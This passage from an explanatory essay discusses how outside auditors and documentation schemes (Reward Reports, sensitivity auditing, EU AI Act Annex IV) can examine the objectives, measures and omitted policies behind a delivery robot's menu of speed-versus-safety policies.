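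The auditor therefore makes a value judgement when he assumes a population, even if he spreads the weights evenly. An even spread implies that people who care only about speed are as common as people who want a balance. If he counts each customer once, he also leaves out pedestrians, whose safety depends on what the customers pick.

Maximum utility loss can be calculated without specifying a population, but it still depends on the units. If the developer multiplied the speed scores by ten, a user shown B and E could lose up to 20 points, while a user shown A and B would still lose at most 5. This would reverse the order of the two pairs even though the robots' behaviour hadn't changed.

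Both measures also depend on which class of users the auditor considers. No weighted sum selects C, so an auditor who tested only weighted sums would find no loss on either measure from removing C from the full menu. But the school with a minimum safety score would be left with the much slower E.

He can make a quick check without calculating anybody's utility. Suppose that for every policy the developer leaves out, she still shows one that is at most ε points worse on each objective. Then no user whose weights add up to 1 can lose more than ε. For B and E, ε is 2, because B is two points slower than A, and this matches the largest loss in the table. For A and E, ε is 4, because A is four points less safe than B, but the largest actual loss is only 1. A low ε is therefore reassuring, while a high one means he should do the full calculation.

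### Reward Reports

An outside audit is easier if the developer recorded her choices as she made them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose that developers keep updating after release. It calls the choice of what to optimise, and how, "a political decision", because that choice can expose different groups to different risks.

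The template has 26 items under six headings. A developer who completes it explains where she got each performance metric, how she measured it, and how she chose the scale of any terms she combined. She also lists metrics she monitors but left out of the reward, and says why. Other items cover the groups whose interests she did not intend to consider and how people can contest the system's decisions. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

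In a completed report, the robot's developer would explain why noise is missing and why a near miss with a toddler counts the same as one with an adult. The template fits a Pareto set less well, because Gilbert and colleagues designed it around a single reward. Developers can use it to compare the behaviour that other specifications would produce, but it has no item for policies withheld from the user or for the default. The robot's developer would have to add D's scores and her reasons for discarding D and installing B. D is also less likely to act as a decoy in the report than on the menu, since most people who choose a policy won't read the report.

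Gilbert and colleagues wrote a trial report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve with user feedback. They consulted the chatbot's designers and used public documents. Their questions concerned authority as much as engineering, and included how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

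*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to other systems that keep adapting to data. It suggests combining users' comments with crowd-sourced data to show how a system is interacting with the world. That would help if pedestrians began to avoid the robot's route and the old safety scores no longer applied.

### What sensitivity auditing adds

A Reward Report depends largely on what the developer is willing to write, whereas critics can do a sensitivity audit themselves if they have enough information. Lo Piano and colleagues applied their checklist to PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses to compare 15-year-olds' skills. The organisers publish a standard error for each country's score. But some countries have exceeded the organisers' limit of 5% on excluded pupils, leaving out groups such as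 recent immigrants and pupils with special educational needs. Allowing for all the uncertainties might show only that a country ranks between fifth and twentieth.

An auditor could report dominance in the same way. If B beats D on both objectives in 90% of repeated trials, users should see that figure instead of a list that omits D.

The checklist also covers the purpose of a model. Lo Piano and colleagues object that PISA treats education as a means to economic growth and neglects its other aims, which better statistics would not fix. Similarly, a careful audit of the robot's speed and safety scores would help someone who objects to its cameras only if the auditor also questioned the choice of objectives.

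### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, and its *Annex IV* lists what that documentation must contain. Developers must describe the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is "designed to optimise for", and why its performance metrics are appropriate. A developer who returned a Pareto set would therefore have to explain at least her objectives and measures.

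The wording on trade-offs is narrower, covering only those in the technical solutions a developer adopts to meet the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. If she gave up some speed to meet one of these requirements, she would have to record that decision. The clause would not apply if she dropped E because slow robots sell badly, although a regulator might argue that this was a key design choice. The three schemes cover the choices behind a Pareto set as follows.

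| Choice | Reward Report | Sensitivity audit | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Metrics included and left out, with reasons | Whose concerns the model misses | What the system is designed to optimise for |
| Measures | How the developer measured and scaled each one | How good the evidence is for each number | Why the metrics are appropriate |
| Assumptions about users | Whose interests are in scope | Any assumption that reviewers question | Assumptions about the people the system is for |
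| Policies left out | Results under other specifications, if tested | Covered if reviewers question the list | No specific item |
| Default | No specific item | Covered if reviewers question it | No specific item |

These legal duties don't apply to high-risk systems yet. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Orrick gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for AI in products covered by existing EU safety legislation.

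Annex III systems that reach the market before their deadline are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also extends simplified documentation from small and medium-sized firms to larger ones with fewer than 750 employees.

Some of the duties might not apply to the delivery robot. It would probably count as machinery, and Orrick notes that the Omnibus reduced the number of AI Act obligations for machinery.

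Pedestrians wouldn't necessarily see the documentation even if the duties applied in full. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. A regulator could therefore investigate why the robot's developer dropped E, but this rule gives the hospital no right to a copy. Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must similarly document what they designed the model to optimise for, according to the same site.

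### Options that nobody computed

A developer can't disclose a policy she never trained. Saltelli and colleagues concede that usually nobody can prove an analysis has included every source of uncertainty. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports (2022)* likewise calls it unrealistic to expect practitioners to set out every possible way of expressing a reward.

The auditor's loss figure is also only a lower bound, even if the scores are accurate, because his search may have missed a better policy. A result of 0 means only that he hasn't found a loss. For example, if he compares the robot's full menu with the developer's own list, the maximum utility loss is 0. Suppose he then runs a different search and finds a policy F with scores of 7 for speed and 9 for safety. A user with a weight of 5/12 on speed values F at about 8.17 and her best option on the old menu at 6.25, so the loss was at least about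 1.92.

He can improve the estimate by combining the results of several search methods. This takes more computing time, and the methods may all miss the same policies. For example, if they all search only for policies that use the pavement, none will find a good route along the cycle lane.

### Choosing the rivals

The auditor also decides which alternatives to test. An auditor paid by the developer has an incentive to pick mild ones that leave the developer's results intact. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that people also exaggerate uncertainty, for example to defeat a regulator's assessment. An opponent of the robot could keep proposing far-fetched measures of safety until one of them made B look dangerous.

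One remedy is to let outsiders nominate the alternatives before anybody sees the results. Lo Piano and colleagues want affected citizens, investigative journalists and whistleblowers to help judge models. The Dutch case supports inviting a broad group, since the weakest assumptions came from outside the institute's own field. But somebody still has to decide whom to invite and when to stop adding alternatives.

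### Unread reports and false authority

Few owners who haven't read a menu of four policies are likely to read 26 items about a robot. A long report can still help them if a regulator or a pedestrians' group reads it and complains. The developer could also put the most useful finding on the menu. If she shows only A and B, for instance, she could add that users who care mostly about safety would do up to 5 points better with a policy she left out.

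A detailed audit may also make a poor choice look respectable. Saltelli and colleagues say that mathematics can be used to confuse outsiders, as the clergy once used Latin, and Lo Piano and colleagues say that larger models carry more authority and discourage criticism. Laufer and colleagues write that anyone can present a decision as optimal by restricting the options and choosing a suitable objective.

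Developers can abuse the loss measures in the same way. A developer who had already decided to show only A and B could define her users as people who put a weight of at least 5/12 on speed, then correctly report an average loss of 0. Readers could object only if she also published that definition. Anyone who claims that a set loses nothing should therefore always state which users the claim covers.

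### Whether disclosure changes designs

The evidence that audits find problems is stronger than the evidence that developers then fix them. Lo Piano and colleagues report that calls to test how far PISA's rankings depend on modelling choices have gone unanswered. They also describe how Nicholas Stern added a sensitivity analysis to his assessment of the cost of climate change after critics challenged it, but they consider the analysis weak. The criticism led to more documentation but did not necessarily change the model. Gilbert and colleagues offered their BlenderBot 3 report as an illustration and did not test whether such reports change designs.

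Outside comments sometimes change an upstream choice, as when business students prompted researchers to add a school's ranking to their master list of objectives. But those researchers wanted a complete list and could easily change it. A robot developer who learns that her menu doesn't meet hospitals' needs may have to pay for new training, and she has little reason to do so if most of her customers are couriers. Disclosure seems more likely to change her mind if hospitals can buy from another developer or a regulator can require her to act.

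Researchers could test this by comparing high-risk systems released before the EU's December 2027 deadline with those released afterwards, and checking whether the later ones include more objectives or offer more options. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to release their systems early.
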